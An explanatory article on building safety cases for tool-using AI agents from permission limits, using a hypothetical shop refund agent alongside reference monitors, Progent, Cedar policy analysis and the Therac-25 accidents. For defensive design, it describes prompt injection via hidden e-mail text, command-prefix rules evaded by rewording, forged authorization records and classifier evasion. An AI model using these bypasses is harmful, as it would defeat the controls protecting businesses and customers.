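# Arguing that an AI agent is safe from its permissions and tool restrictions

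## What does it mean to argue safety from what an agent can do?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, so that its output can move money, change files or send messages. One way to judge whether an agent is safe enough for a job is to study how its developer trained the model, how the model behaved in tests and what it tends to do when it is able to (its *propensity*). A *permission argument* instead relies mainly on a limit on what the agent can do, such as which tools it has, which accounts it can reach, how much money it can spend or which actions need a person's approval. If the limit rules out a harm, it does so even when the model is badly trained.

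This kind of argument comes from computer security, where *least privilege* is an old rule that a program should get only the permissions its task needs. A *permission* is an action that the system will carry out directly when the program requests it. An agent's requests come from a language model, whose behaviour nobody wrote line by line, and people disagree about how much of the case for safety can rest on permissions.

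### The refund agent

Definitions of "agent" vary. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He also recorded a looser definition used by OpenAI, a system that works independently on a user's behalf. The loop definition is more useful here because it separates the model from the software that runs its tools. The model only produces text, some of which consists of *tool calls*, requests that a program carry out an action. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model. According to *Agent harnesses*, a handbook page from the software vendor Modular, it keeps the state of the conversation, offers the tools, executes approved actions, returns the results and determines whether to prompt the model again or stop.

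Suppose an online shop has put an agent on its returns mailbox. The agent has four tools, which let it read customer e-mail, look up an order (what the customer bought, the price, the address, any earlier refund), issue a refund on an order, and send a reply in the shop's name. Anyone who has the address can write to it, including people who aren't customers. The shop's staff wrote the agent's instructions but did not train the model, which they rent from a developer.

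A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The harness passes the message to the model, which produces a request to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces a request to refund £30, and the harness, not the model, sends it to the payment system. The model also writes a reply to the customer, which the harness sends.

The shop wants to exclude four harms:

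- money going to someone who did not pay for the order, or more money going back than the order cost;
- refunds that nobody is owed, in numbers that hurt the shop;
- one customer's details reaching another person;
- replies that deceive a customer or commit the shop to something it never agreed to.

None of these requires a malicious model. In its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic describes *prompt injection* as an attacker's attempt to override or manipulate an assistant's instructions by inserting malicious text. The kettle e-mail might contain a line in white type saying that the shop's policy has changed and that every order from the past month is due a refund. The model receives both the shop's instructions and the customer's message as text, so it may follow the message instead of the instructions.

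What the agent could do about that line depends on its *affordances*. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023) define these as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system's environment makes available to it. They distinguish affordances from propensities and from absolute capabilities, which are the things a system could do given any set of affordances. For a model that has the skill to browse the web but no internet connection, browsing is an absolute capability but not a *contextual* one, meaning something it can do right now.

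Their further category, *reachable* capabilities, matters most for a permission argument because it also includes what a system could do with affordances it can obtain from its current position. In their example, GPT-4 may fail to add two six-digit numbers, but with a browser it can find a calculator. So a list of the refund agent's four tools doesn't cover everything it can do. If a well-phrased reply could get a staff member to change a setting, then changing that setting is also a reachable capability. The computer security term for this wider set is *authority*, meaning everything the agent can bring about with its permissions, directly or through other programs and people. Sharkey and colleagues also recommend an audit before anyone expands a system's affordances, so giving the refund agent a fifth tool would call for a new audit even if the model stayed the same.

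### Claims, arguments and evidence

A permission argument is usually part of a *safety case*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised case, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Nuclear power and aviation both use safety cases. The method developed after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that following design rules had not made developers think hard about the safety of their own systems. Under this method, a system is treated as unsafe until its developer has argued convincingly that it is safe, and a record of following good practices does not count as such an argument.

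*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. *Evidence* is an artefact that establishes facts people can trust. An *argument* is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. For the shop, one claim might be that the agent never returns more money on an order than the customer paid. The argument would be that money can leave only through the refund tool, and that the payment system refuses any refund that would take the total refunded above the price. The evidence would include the payment system's code and settings, a list of every credential the harness holds, and the results of deliberate attempts to get an excessive refund through.

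A *defeater* is something that, if true, would make a claim in the case fail. Here, an administrator password accidentally left in the harness's settings would be a defeater, because it would give the agent a second way to reach the money.

Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that safety cases give false assurance because good ones are very hard to write and review. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though practitioners mostly think it does. The criticism is weaker when an outsider can check the premises, and it is easier to check that the harness holds only the listed credentials than that the model is honest.

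### The infant and the prisoner

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for AI safety into four categories and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond might be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet (*inability*), is in jail (*control*), or does not steal (*trustworthiness*). We might also believe it is safe because the head of the security service has given an assurance that it is (*deference*). The control argument depends on the jail continuing to hold the robber, whereas the infant would be harmless anywhere.

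The shop can't argue from inability, because any model that can put the right figure into a refund request can also put in the wrong one. Clymer and colleagues expected developers in general to rely first on inability, then on control, and then on trustworthiness as systems became more powerful.

A permission argument is a kind of control argument, which assumes that the untrusted models and users pursue their best available strategy for causing harm. The shop should therefore reason as if a clever thief were writing the model's outputs. The most similar argument in the 2024 report is the *isolation* argument, which has two premises: that the system can influence the world only through a few intended channels, and that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome through them. Isolation makes a system less useful because most cognitive work requires contact with the world. Clymer and colleagues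 judged that isolated systems could not automate even half of cognitive work.

The refund agent has channels to the payment system and to customers' inboxes, so the argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. That premise is easier to establish for the payment system than for the inboxes. An engineer can work through everything the agent could do with an order number and an amount, but nobody can work through everything it could do with a reply, which is free text addressed to a person.

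The jail comparison also hides a difference within the control category. Some controls depend on the agent's *capability*, meaning what it could do if it tried. For example, a second model that watches the agent's outputs works only as long as the agent cannot fool it. But if a refund tool has no field for a card number, and the payment system always returns money to the card that paid, the tool gives the agent no way to redirect a refund, however capable it is. Permission arguments are strongest when the harmful action is unavailable in this way.

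### Four kinds of limit

Lee and colleagues list four limits that a designer can impose from outside the model. They classify these limits under "capability-limited" claims, where "capability" has a looser meaning than it does above.

| Limit | Example from Lee and colleagues | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actuation | No direct commands to industrial equipment | No control over the warehouse's machinery |
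| Access | No connection to external databases or the internet | No route to payroll, supplier contracts or the open web |
| Tool use | Only whitelisted tools, inside an isolated environment | Only the four tools |
| Modality | Text only, with no images, audio or video | The harness strips attachments before the model gets the message |

These kinds of restriction overlap in practice. For example, giving an agent a lookup tool that can search the whole order database adds only one tool to its list, but also gives it access to all the data in that database.

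Lee and colleagues contrast these control-based limits with *intrinsic* ones, which depend on the model itself: it lacks certain knowledge, has no persistent goals, or refuses. A claim that the model will refuse is intrinsic if the refusal comes from training, and control-based if a filter or wrapper around the model does the refusing. A permission argument can use only control-based claims.

### "For every output"

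The claim at the centre of a permission argument has a definite logical form. Let *O* be the set of all sequences of outputs the model could produce. Let *R*(*o*) be the set of outcomes that can follow from a sequence *o*, given anything that customers, staff and other programs might do. Let *H* be the set of harms on the shop's list. The claim is:

for every *o* in *O*, *R*(*o*) ∩ *H* = ∅

This means that nothing the model writes can lead to a harm on the list. *O* includes outputs that the model would produce only once in a billion runs or only under attack.

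There are too many of these sequences to check one at a time. The harness makes the problem smaller, because any text that is not a valid call to one of the four tools does nothing. For the claim about excessive refunds, let *p* be the price the customer paid and *r* the total refunded so far on that order. The payment system accepts a refund of a positive amount *a* only if *r* + *a* ≤ *p*. The total *r* starts at zero, an accepted refund leaves it at or below *p*, and a refused one leaves it unchanged. We can therefore conclude, without assuming anything about the model, that *r* never exceeds *p* after any number of calls in any order.

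The proof has to cover sequences of calls, not just individual ones. If the payment system compared each refund with the price but ignored earlier refunds, every call would pass the check, and two of them could pay the customer double. What the list of harms includes matters just as much. The proof rules out excessive refunds, but the agent could still give undeserved ones, even refunding in full every order the shop has ever taken, to customers who are happy with what they bought.

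Behavioural testing supports a different kind of claim. Suppose the shop sends the agent 10,000 test e-mails and finds no bad refunds. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, the test would still find none about one time in twenty, so it cannot confidently rule out that rate. At 1,000 messages a day, that rate would mean about 110 bad refunds a year. This reasoning also assumes that real mail resembles the test mail, and an attacker will try to send mail that doesn't. Clymer and colleagues call the rare inputs that lead to catastrophic failure "black swans" and point out that they can be missing from an evaluation but appear in use, because use involves so many more inputs. They also describe models that resist manipulation when people put little effort into it but fail when people put in a lot.

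Tests are still useful in a permission argument, but they target the *enforcement point*, the mechanism outside the model that allows or refuses each action. The shop's testers should attack the payment check directly, with malformed amounts and simultaneous requests, since one successful attack refutes a "for every" claim. The uncertainty is now about whether ordinary software does what the proof assumed, rather than about the model. Engineers have more practice with that kind of uncertainty, but they still get it wrong.

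### Instructions and restrictions

The shop could also have written "never refund more than the order cost" in the agent's prompt. That is worth doing, but it adds nothing to a permission argument. An instruction is text in the model's input, so it can make some sequences in *O* less likely, but it doesn't remove any of them or change what any of them would cause.

Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code that the harness, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Instructions in a prompt, or in the file of standing instructions that users can add, affect what the model tries to do but not what the harness allows.

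Some real restrictions are narrower than they look. For example, a Claude Code user can have the harness refuse commands that begin with "git push", which upload code to a shared repository, but the rule does not match the same command written as "git -C . push". Anthropic says that such a rule covers the form the model usually produces and is not a security boundary around the program, and it directs users who need a boundary to *sandboxing*. The University of Vermont tells its users that in a sandbox, the operating system's kernel enforces the boundary around a command and everything that command starts, regardless of what the command does. A UT Austin lecture on agent permissions describes such limits as ones that hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

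A rule that blocks commands by their wording supports only a narrow "for every" claim, that no command with that wording will run. It does not support the claim that no code will leave the machine. The shop would make the same mistake if it blocked replies containing a sixteen-digit number and concluded that card numbers could not get out, because the model can spell the digits as words. One rough check is to imagine the prompt deleted and see which harms on the list are still impossible. An excessive refund is still impossible because the payment system rejects it. But if only a sentence in the prompt kept the agent from giving a customer's address to a stranger, the agent could now do so.

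## What must be true for a permission limit to hold whatever the model does?

The proof that refunds never exceed the price assumed that every refund goes through the payment system's check and that the check works. Computer security has dealt with assumptions like these for decades. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and it asked a panel of specialists how to protect such a machine from its own users. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's answer, which assumed a user with a legitimate account who can run any program. A permission argument makes a similar assumption about the model, that it can produce any output.

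### The reference monitor

The panel recommended a design based on a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, a mechanism checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson required the mechanism to run on every attempt, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If it is too big for that, nobody can know that it works in every case, so nobody has grounds to certify the system.

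Anderson's example of a failure was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but for input and output the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that protection switched off. The operating system couldn't be relied on as the checking mechanism, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, and testers had already broken into it. A harness that loads plug-ins and runs shell commands has a similar problem. The shop is better off relying on the few lines in the payment system that compare a refund with the price.

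Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Three of these matter most here. *Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If the shop's software reused an earlier result showing that an order was refundable, it might pay the same refund twice.

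*Fail-safe defaults* means the system refuses everything except what someone has explicitly permitted. The rule is meant to make mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly without anyone noticing. *Least privilege* also shortens the safety argument, because fewer programs can misuse a given permission and so fewer need an audit.

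Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that using another language model to judge each tool call undermines the whole approach. A model that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still lets 1% through, and attackers can search systematically for innocent-looking inputs that succeed. No one can prove that the model will always apply the policy. Such a model may still be a useful extra defence, but we can claim that a limit holds for every possible output only if ordinary software enforces it.

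### Five claims

Suppose that one of the harms on the shop's list happens anyway. Perhaps the harmful action never reached the enforcement point. If it did and got through, either the rules allowed it or the rules in force were not the ones the shop had checked, because the agent or a person had changed them. The harm might also have come from something the shop meant to allow, such as a reply that persuades an employee to pay. To exclude all of these possibilities, the shop has to establish five claims:

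1. Every consequential action passes the enforcement point.
2. The policy there excludes every route to the listed harms.
3. The agent cannot change the policy or the mechanism that applies it.
4. The configuration in force is the one that somebody analysed.
5. The channels left open are harmless, or the harm they can do has a limit.

The claims about passing the enforcement point and about tampering come directly from Anderson's requirements, and keeping the mechanism small makes it practical to gather evidence for them. Anderson could largely take the policy for granted because the military already had rules about who could read what, but the shop has to write its own.

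The obvious place to enforce an agent's permissions is the tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses the tool call as its unit of analysis because software can check each call when it is made, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. This works well when a call has a definite meaning, such as "refund £30", but badly when an agent operates a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, since the same click could refund an order or close a window. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system, ceLLMate, that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website.

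Even a good checkpoint covers only what goes through it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a gateway for agents that blocks every tool call routed through it unless a policy allows the call. The policy doesn't cover tools the agent reaches some other way. Showing that the limit holds therefore requires an inventory of every credential and network connection the agent can use, which cannot be drawn from the gateway's settings.

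An attacker can tamper with the rules directly. Christodorescu and colleagues classify an attack on the coding agent Amp, which ended in arbitrary command execution, as a failure of tamper resistance. An attacker can also leave the rules alone and change the facts they depend on. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested a method that hides a dangerous tool from the agent until the system has recorded that its use is authorised. On their own benchmark, the method stopped the targeted calls that attackers tried to induce when only trusted steps could create the record, but it failed when injected text could forge the record.

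The shop could easily make this mistake. Suppose it allows refunds only on orders marked "goods returned". This rule works if a warehouse scanner sets the mark. But if the agent sets it after reading the customer's e-mail, the customer can make the order eligible for a refund just by claiming to have posted the goods.

### The argument for the refund agent

For this example, let the refund tool take three arguments: an order, an amount and a recipient. The payment system applies this rule:

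```
allow issue_refund(order, amount, recipient) when
    amount > 0
    and amount <= paid(order) - refunded(order)
    and recipient == paying_card(order)
    and refunded_today() + amount <= 5000
block every other refund
```

The payment system looks up the price, the earlier refunds, the card and the day's total in its own records. If the model supplied those values, it could choose ones that met the conditions. Leaving out the recipient argument, as suggested earlier, would give the shop less to check.

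Anderson warned that a reference monitor depends on reliably identifying every user. The shop can't do that, because anyone can put a false sender's name on an e-mail. This rule avoids the problem for refunds, because the money goes back to the card used for the purchase, whoever asks for it.

The top claim of the full argument is that, whatever the model writes, refunds go only to the card that paid, never exceed the price of the order, and total at most £5,000 a day.

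- Every refund the agent can cause passes the payment system's check.
  - Evidence: a list of every credential the harness and its tools hold, and failed attempts to reach the bank by any other route.
  - Defeater: the order-lookup tool accepts database commands, one of which can create a refund.
- The rule excludes refunds to the wrong card, above the price or above the daily total.
  - Evidence: the proof about running totals, plus a review of the code that applies the rule.
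  - Defeater: two simultaneous requests both read the old total before either updates it.
- The agent cannot change the rule, the checking code or the payment records.
  - Evidence: the access settings on all three, and failed attempts to write to them from the agent's account.
  - Defeater: the harness runs under an account that can edit the rule file.
- The payment system is running the rule and code that the shop analysed.
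  - Evidence: at every start-up, a program compares the live files with the reviewed ones.
  - Defeater: during a busy sale, an engineer set the check to record violations without blocking them, and forgot to set it back.
- The agent's remaining actions cannot get round the top claim.
  - Evidence: lookups only read data, replies go only to customers, and the daily total limits undeserved refunds.
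  - Defeater: support staff honour any refund that a reply has promised, using their own payment accounts.

The top claim depends on all five branches holding, so a single defeater breaks it. The defeater involving support staff concerns the agent's authority, because the agent can cause a payment through an account it has no permission to use.

This tree covers only money. Keeping one customer's details from another depends on how the lookup and reply tools combine. The shop cannot build a tree like this against deceptive replies, because the harm is in the words themselves. The limit on undeserved refunds is also fairly crude. Surapani and colleagues say the two main unsolved problems in agent authorization are limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions and enforcing authorization while the agent is running.

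### How Progent checks a tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built *Progent*, a system that sits between an agent and its tools and applies rules to each call. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, or match text against a pattern.

When the model requests a call, Progent checks the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid calls. The first rule whose conditions match the arguments determines whether the call is allowed, and if no rule matches, Progent blocks it. No language model takes part in this decision. When Progent blocks a call, by default it sends the agent an error message with the reason, so the agent can continue with the legitimate part of its task.

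For the cracked kettle, a Progent rule might allow `issue_refund` only when the order belongs to the customer and the amount is at most 30. These conditions apply to one call at a time, so the payment system still has to keep a running total of refunds.

The permissions an agent needs can change during a task. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that someone has e-mailed. At first the agent needs permission only to find that e-mail. The list then turns out to require reading other messages and posting a summary on Slack. When the agent discovers needs like these, a language model proposes a new policy, and Progent checks whether the proposal would add any permissions.

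Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that the current policy *P* allows, and let *P*′ be the proposed policy. Progent applies the proposal automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked. Any other proposal requires approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one. To make the comparison, Progent uses an *SMT solver*, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or shows that none exist. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that *P*′ would allow and *P* would not. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *monotonic confinement*: between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink.

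Progent made prompt injection attacks succeed far less often on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which covers tasks such as banking, travel and office work, the success rate fell from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0% with Progent. On Agent Security Bench, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as good at their legitimate tasks.

In these tests, however, Progent automatically approved every proposed expansion of the policy, to represent a careless user. The solver therefore could not stop any permission from being added, so monotonic confinement had no effect. The low attack rates show mainly that GPT-4o, which wrote the policies, usually wrote good ones. That is encouraging evidence about GPT-4o's behaviour on these attacks, but it doesn't show that the limit would hold for every possible output.

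### What a solver can prove about a policy

A team that writes its permission rules by hand can use a solver to check them for mistakes. AWS designed its policy language, Cedar, to support this kind of analysis. Cedar policies specify who may do what, to which resource and under what conditions.

*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar refuses a request unless at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. If a policy causes an error, Cedar ignores it. This is safe for a permit policy, because it can only lead to more refusals, but if a forbid policy is ignored, a permit policy may allow a request that should have been blocked. The shop would therefore do better to put the refund limit inside the permit policy than to write a broad permit policy and a separate forbid policy.

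To compare two sets of policies, Cedar's tools translate each into a formula and use a solver to search for a request, together with the stored data it depends on, that one set allows and the other refuses. If no such case exists, the two sets always authorise exactly the same requests. *Cedar* (2024) reports that the translation is sound, complete and decidable, which means that the solver doesn't miss real differences or report false ones, and can in principle always reach an answer. The designers achieved this by restricting what the language can express.

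A refund example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* shows how such a comparison can help. The stated requirements are that only a user called John can process refunds, and that refunds are limited to "$500 or less", but the policy tests whether the amount is *less than* 500. If someone wrote the stated requirements as a second policy, the solver would find that the two differ on a request from John for exactly $500. The mistake is harmless because it refuses a legitimate refund rather than allowing an improper one, and Saltzer and Schroeder wanted mistakes to fail this way.

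The corrected policy would still not protect the shop. It has no condition on the order, the recipient or earlier refunds, so John's agent could repeatedly refund $500 on the same order. It would also allow a negative amount, unless something else excludes one. The solver could correctly prove that this policy matches the requirements, but somebody still has to work out whether the requirements exclude the harms on the shop's list.

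### What the tool does after the rule allows the call

The solver works with tool names and arguments, without information about what the tool does with them. In AWS's tutorial, the refund tool is a separate program that a developer registers with the gateway, along with a file describing its inputs, such as the refund amount. The Cedar policy can test the amount in the request but not how much money the program sends.

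Suppose the shop's policy caps refunds at 3,000, meaning pence, but the refund program reads the figure as pounds. A permitted call could then pay out £3,000. Or suppose the program retries whenever the bank is slow to respond, so one permitted call sometimes pays twice. The proof about the policy would still hold in both cases. Iyer and Suresh Babu accept the same limitation in their method, which does not prevent harm from incorrect tool descriptions or from bad arguments to a tool the agent is authorised to use.

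The shop therefore needs separate evidence about the refund program, from reading its code and testing it with awkward inputs. It also helps to enforce the limit as close as possible to the point where money is paid out. If the payment system enforces the limit by counting the pounds it pays out, it can block payments over the limit whether the refund program or the agent made the mistake.

Some policies depend on a model even though they look like ordinary rules. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes a newer AWS option that lets a Cedar policy consult Guardrails, a service that scores a request from 0 to 1, and compare the score with a threshold. AWS promises "deterministic enforcement" outside the agent's code in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. The comparison with the threshold can be deterministic, but a classifier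 produces the score, and an attacker may be able to find a harmful request that gets a passing score. A rule like this needs the same kind of behavioural testing as the model it restricts.

### When a language model writes the policy

People use models to write policies because no developer could prepare one in advance for every request a general-purpose agent might receive. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". Under least privilege, the agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change.

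Progent generates its policies automatically for this reason, and AWS lets customers describe a policy in ordinary language instead of writing it in Cedar. The shop needs such help much less for its refund agent. The agent does the same job all day, so the shop can write its few rules by hand and check them carefully.

When a model writes the policy, software enforces the policy's mistakes as reliably as the rest of it. The claim that the policy excludes every route to harm then depends on what the model wrote, possibly after reading text from an attacker. Shi and colleagues take some sensible precautions. The model writes the first policy from the user's request alone, before reading any outside material. Later, without seeing the result of the latest tool call, it decides whether the policy may need updating, and it reads the result only if it decides that an update is needed.

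These precautions depend on the user's request being benign. The refund agent gets its requests by e-mail, and anyone who has the address can send one. If the shop gave that e-mail to the policy-writing model as the user's request, an attacker could ask for the permissions directly.

Monotonic confinement doesn't solve this either, because it restricts only changes to the policy. If the first policy is too broad, the solver will accept it as the starting point. The first policies in the AgentDojo tests were fairly good. Without any updates, they reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%. The failures on Agent Security Bench came mostly from malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand,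 no attacks succeeded.

Human review of the model's policies also reduced the AgentDojo rate to zero, and only 6% of updates needed approval. But the experiment assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would always reject a malicious address, so it is weak evidence of how a tired employee would perform. Progent also does not address harm done within the permissions a task needs, such as an undeserved refund to a genuine customer. For this reason, Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel.

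It is safer to let the model write rules only within limits that a person has fixed. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, propose a similar design, in which the rules for sharing data adjust automatically but the adjustments cannot alter the firewall. The shop could then base its permission argument on the fixed limits alone and treat the model's rules as an extra precaution.

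Progent also offers fixed policies, and nothing the model writes can allow a call that a fixed policy forbids. But if the fixed policy neither allows nor forbids a call, the model's policy applies, so anyone relying on fixed policies must explicitly forbid every call they need to block. A tool they forget to mention will be available whenever the model's policy allows it.

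## Does it matter whether the limit is in hardware or in software?

Every limit in the shop's argument so far is in software. Many safety engineers would be uneasy about that and would prefer a physical limit, such as a fuse, a lock or a switch. Their standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had replaced many of the physical safety devices used on earlier machines with software checks. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

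### The Therac-25 and the Therac-20

The Therac-25 fired a beam of electrons. For shallow tissue, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. For deeper tissue, a target turned the electrons into X-rays and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the current. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. The basic hazard was firing the beam at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, without the filter to weaken it.

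Earlier machines guarded against this with *interlocks*, devices that make a dangerous action impossible unless a safe condition holds. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the electron beam and mechanical interlocks protected the rest of the machine. The machine could work without its computer, which only added convenience. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these protections on the Therac-25, where the same software moved the turntable and checked its position.

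In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the patient needed electrons, and quickly corrected the entry. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and a programming error made it miss changes entered during most of that time. It moved the turntable to match the correction but left the beam set for X-rays. When the operator started the treatment, the machine stopped, showing "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one she had requested. Harmless stoppages were common, so she pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. The same error killed another patient at the same centre that spring.

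The Therac-20's software contained this error too, but it injured nobody. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on his Therac-20 whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, he found that the students' odd ways of editing the settings triggered the same bug, but protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The two machines also differed in other ways, but comparisons this close are rare in accident histories.

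Removing the Tyler bug would not have made the Therac-25 safe. In January 1987 a different one caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. While preparing a treatment, the program ran a set-up routine hundreds of times. A variable called Class3 recorded whether the turntable still needed checking, and zero meant that it didn't. Each pass through the routine was supposed to make Class3 nonzero, but the programmer had done this by adding one to it. Class3 occupied a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so after *n* passes, counting from zero, its value was

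Class3 = *n* mod 256

On every 256th pass, Class3 returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button during one of those passes. The beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for aiming a light at the patient, who may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL repaired the program by making it store a fixed nonzero number in Class3 instead of adding one.

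### The numbers in AECL's safety analysis

AECL had analysed the machine's safety in 1983 with a *fault tree*, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and left out any that remained. It gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either. Leveson and Turner infer that these figures covered only hardware failures in the computer. The figures may have been reasonable for that purpose, but they did not account for a programming error that skipped a check once in every 256 passes.

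After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position. It redesigned the switch system and claimed that this improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude, though it admitted that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. When a patient in Yakima developed strange burns that December, the hospital's staff thought an overdose unlikely, partly because of AECL's claim.

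Leveson and Turner suspect that AECL got the figure by multiplying the probability that a switch would fail by the probabilities that other interlocks would fail. For two protections *A* and *B*, the correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(*A* fails) × P(*B* fails, given that *A* has failed)

If protections *A* and *B* are independent, the probability that *B* fails when *A* has failed is *B*'s ordinary failure rate. But if both rely on the same program, one bug can disable them together, and that probability may be close to 1. A shop would therefore be wrong to count the agent's good behaviour and a check performed by the same model as two independent protections.

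A later analysis of the Therac-25 assumed a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for every kind of software error. In *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to their article, Leveson and Turner compare this to assigning one rate to every possible failure of a car. Another part of the analysis was better reasoned. An outside consultant read the code that controlled the beam's energy and the magnets that spread it, but could not become confident that it was reliable, because it was too complex and time was short. AECL therefore added interlocks that did not depend on the computer. A permission argument similarly relies on limits that do not depend on the model, because we cannot be confident that the model is reliable.

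### What the added hardware provided

AECL eventually agreed to fit a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, an independent sensor for the turntable's position, and an interlock that blocked the beam if the turntable was in the wrong place. A consultant had recommended an independent check of the turntable in September 1985, and the Canadian regulator had requested one that November. Four more patients received overdoses before AECL announced the check. One clinic had already added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant.

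The pulse circuit helped because it was independent of the program and did not read Class3 or any other variable that a bug could corrupt. It was also simple. It compared a signal with a fixed threshold, and an engineer could work through the few ways it might fail. Leveson and Turner note that hardware usually has far fewer ways of failing than software, which makes its failures easier to protect against.

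The Therac-20's fuses also *failed safe*. A blown fuse stopped the treatment, which was inconvenient but harmless. The Therac-25's dose sensors were hardware too, but their failure was dangerous. The intense beam overwhelmed them, so they registered a low dose, which gave the operator in Tyler a reason to continue.

Software can have all of these properties. The shop's payment check is independent if it runs under an account that the harness cannot use, and simple if it consists of a few comparisons. It fails safe if refunds wait whenever the payment records are unavailable. Physical devices can lack these properties. Three switches indicated the Therac-25's turntable position, and a single broken connection could make their signal ambiguous. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on the case thirty years later, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups still in use.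 A relay is not an independent protection if it opens only on the faulty program's command.

Hardware limits still have an advantage, because nobody can alter a fuse by sending it a message. An attacker with the right password can rewrite a payment rule from another country, but has to visit the building to replace a circuit. This matters more when the component being limited is good at finding flaws in software, as some language models are. But much modern hardware runs updatable software of its own, so the shop should check who can change a device, and from where, before trusting it more because it is physical.

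### IEC 61508 and Simplex

Industrial safety standards have turned some of this into rules. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and programmable safety equipment, is organised around *safety functions*, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It sorts them into four grades by how rarely they must fail. For a function in continuous use, the lowest grade allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and the highest allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸.

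The standard lets a manufacturer leave the ordinary control system out of these requirements only if the safety functions are separate from and independent of it. Even then, the manufacturer may not claim that the control system's rate of dangerous failures is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one every eleven years. Under that rule, AECL could not have claimed nearly as much reliability as it did for an unexamined program.

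In the shop's case, the agent corresponds to the ordinary control system and the payment check to the safety function. But the hourly rates don't apply well here, because they suit components that fail at random. For software, the standard relies mainly on prescribed development methods. It also matters whether someone is trying to cause the failure. The operator in Yakima hit the 256th pass by chance, but an attacker who knew about Class3 would have tried to hit it deliberately.

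Shutting down is a good response for a radiation machine, because a patient can come back tomorrow, but not for an aircraft in flight. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design called *Simplex* for systems that must keep running. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a small piece of decision logic switches between it and a simple backup controller that engineers have verified.

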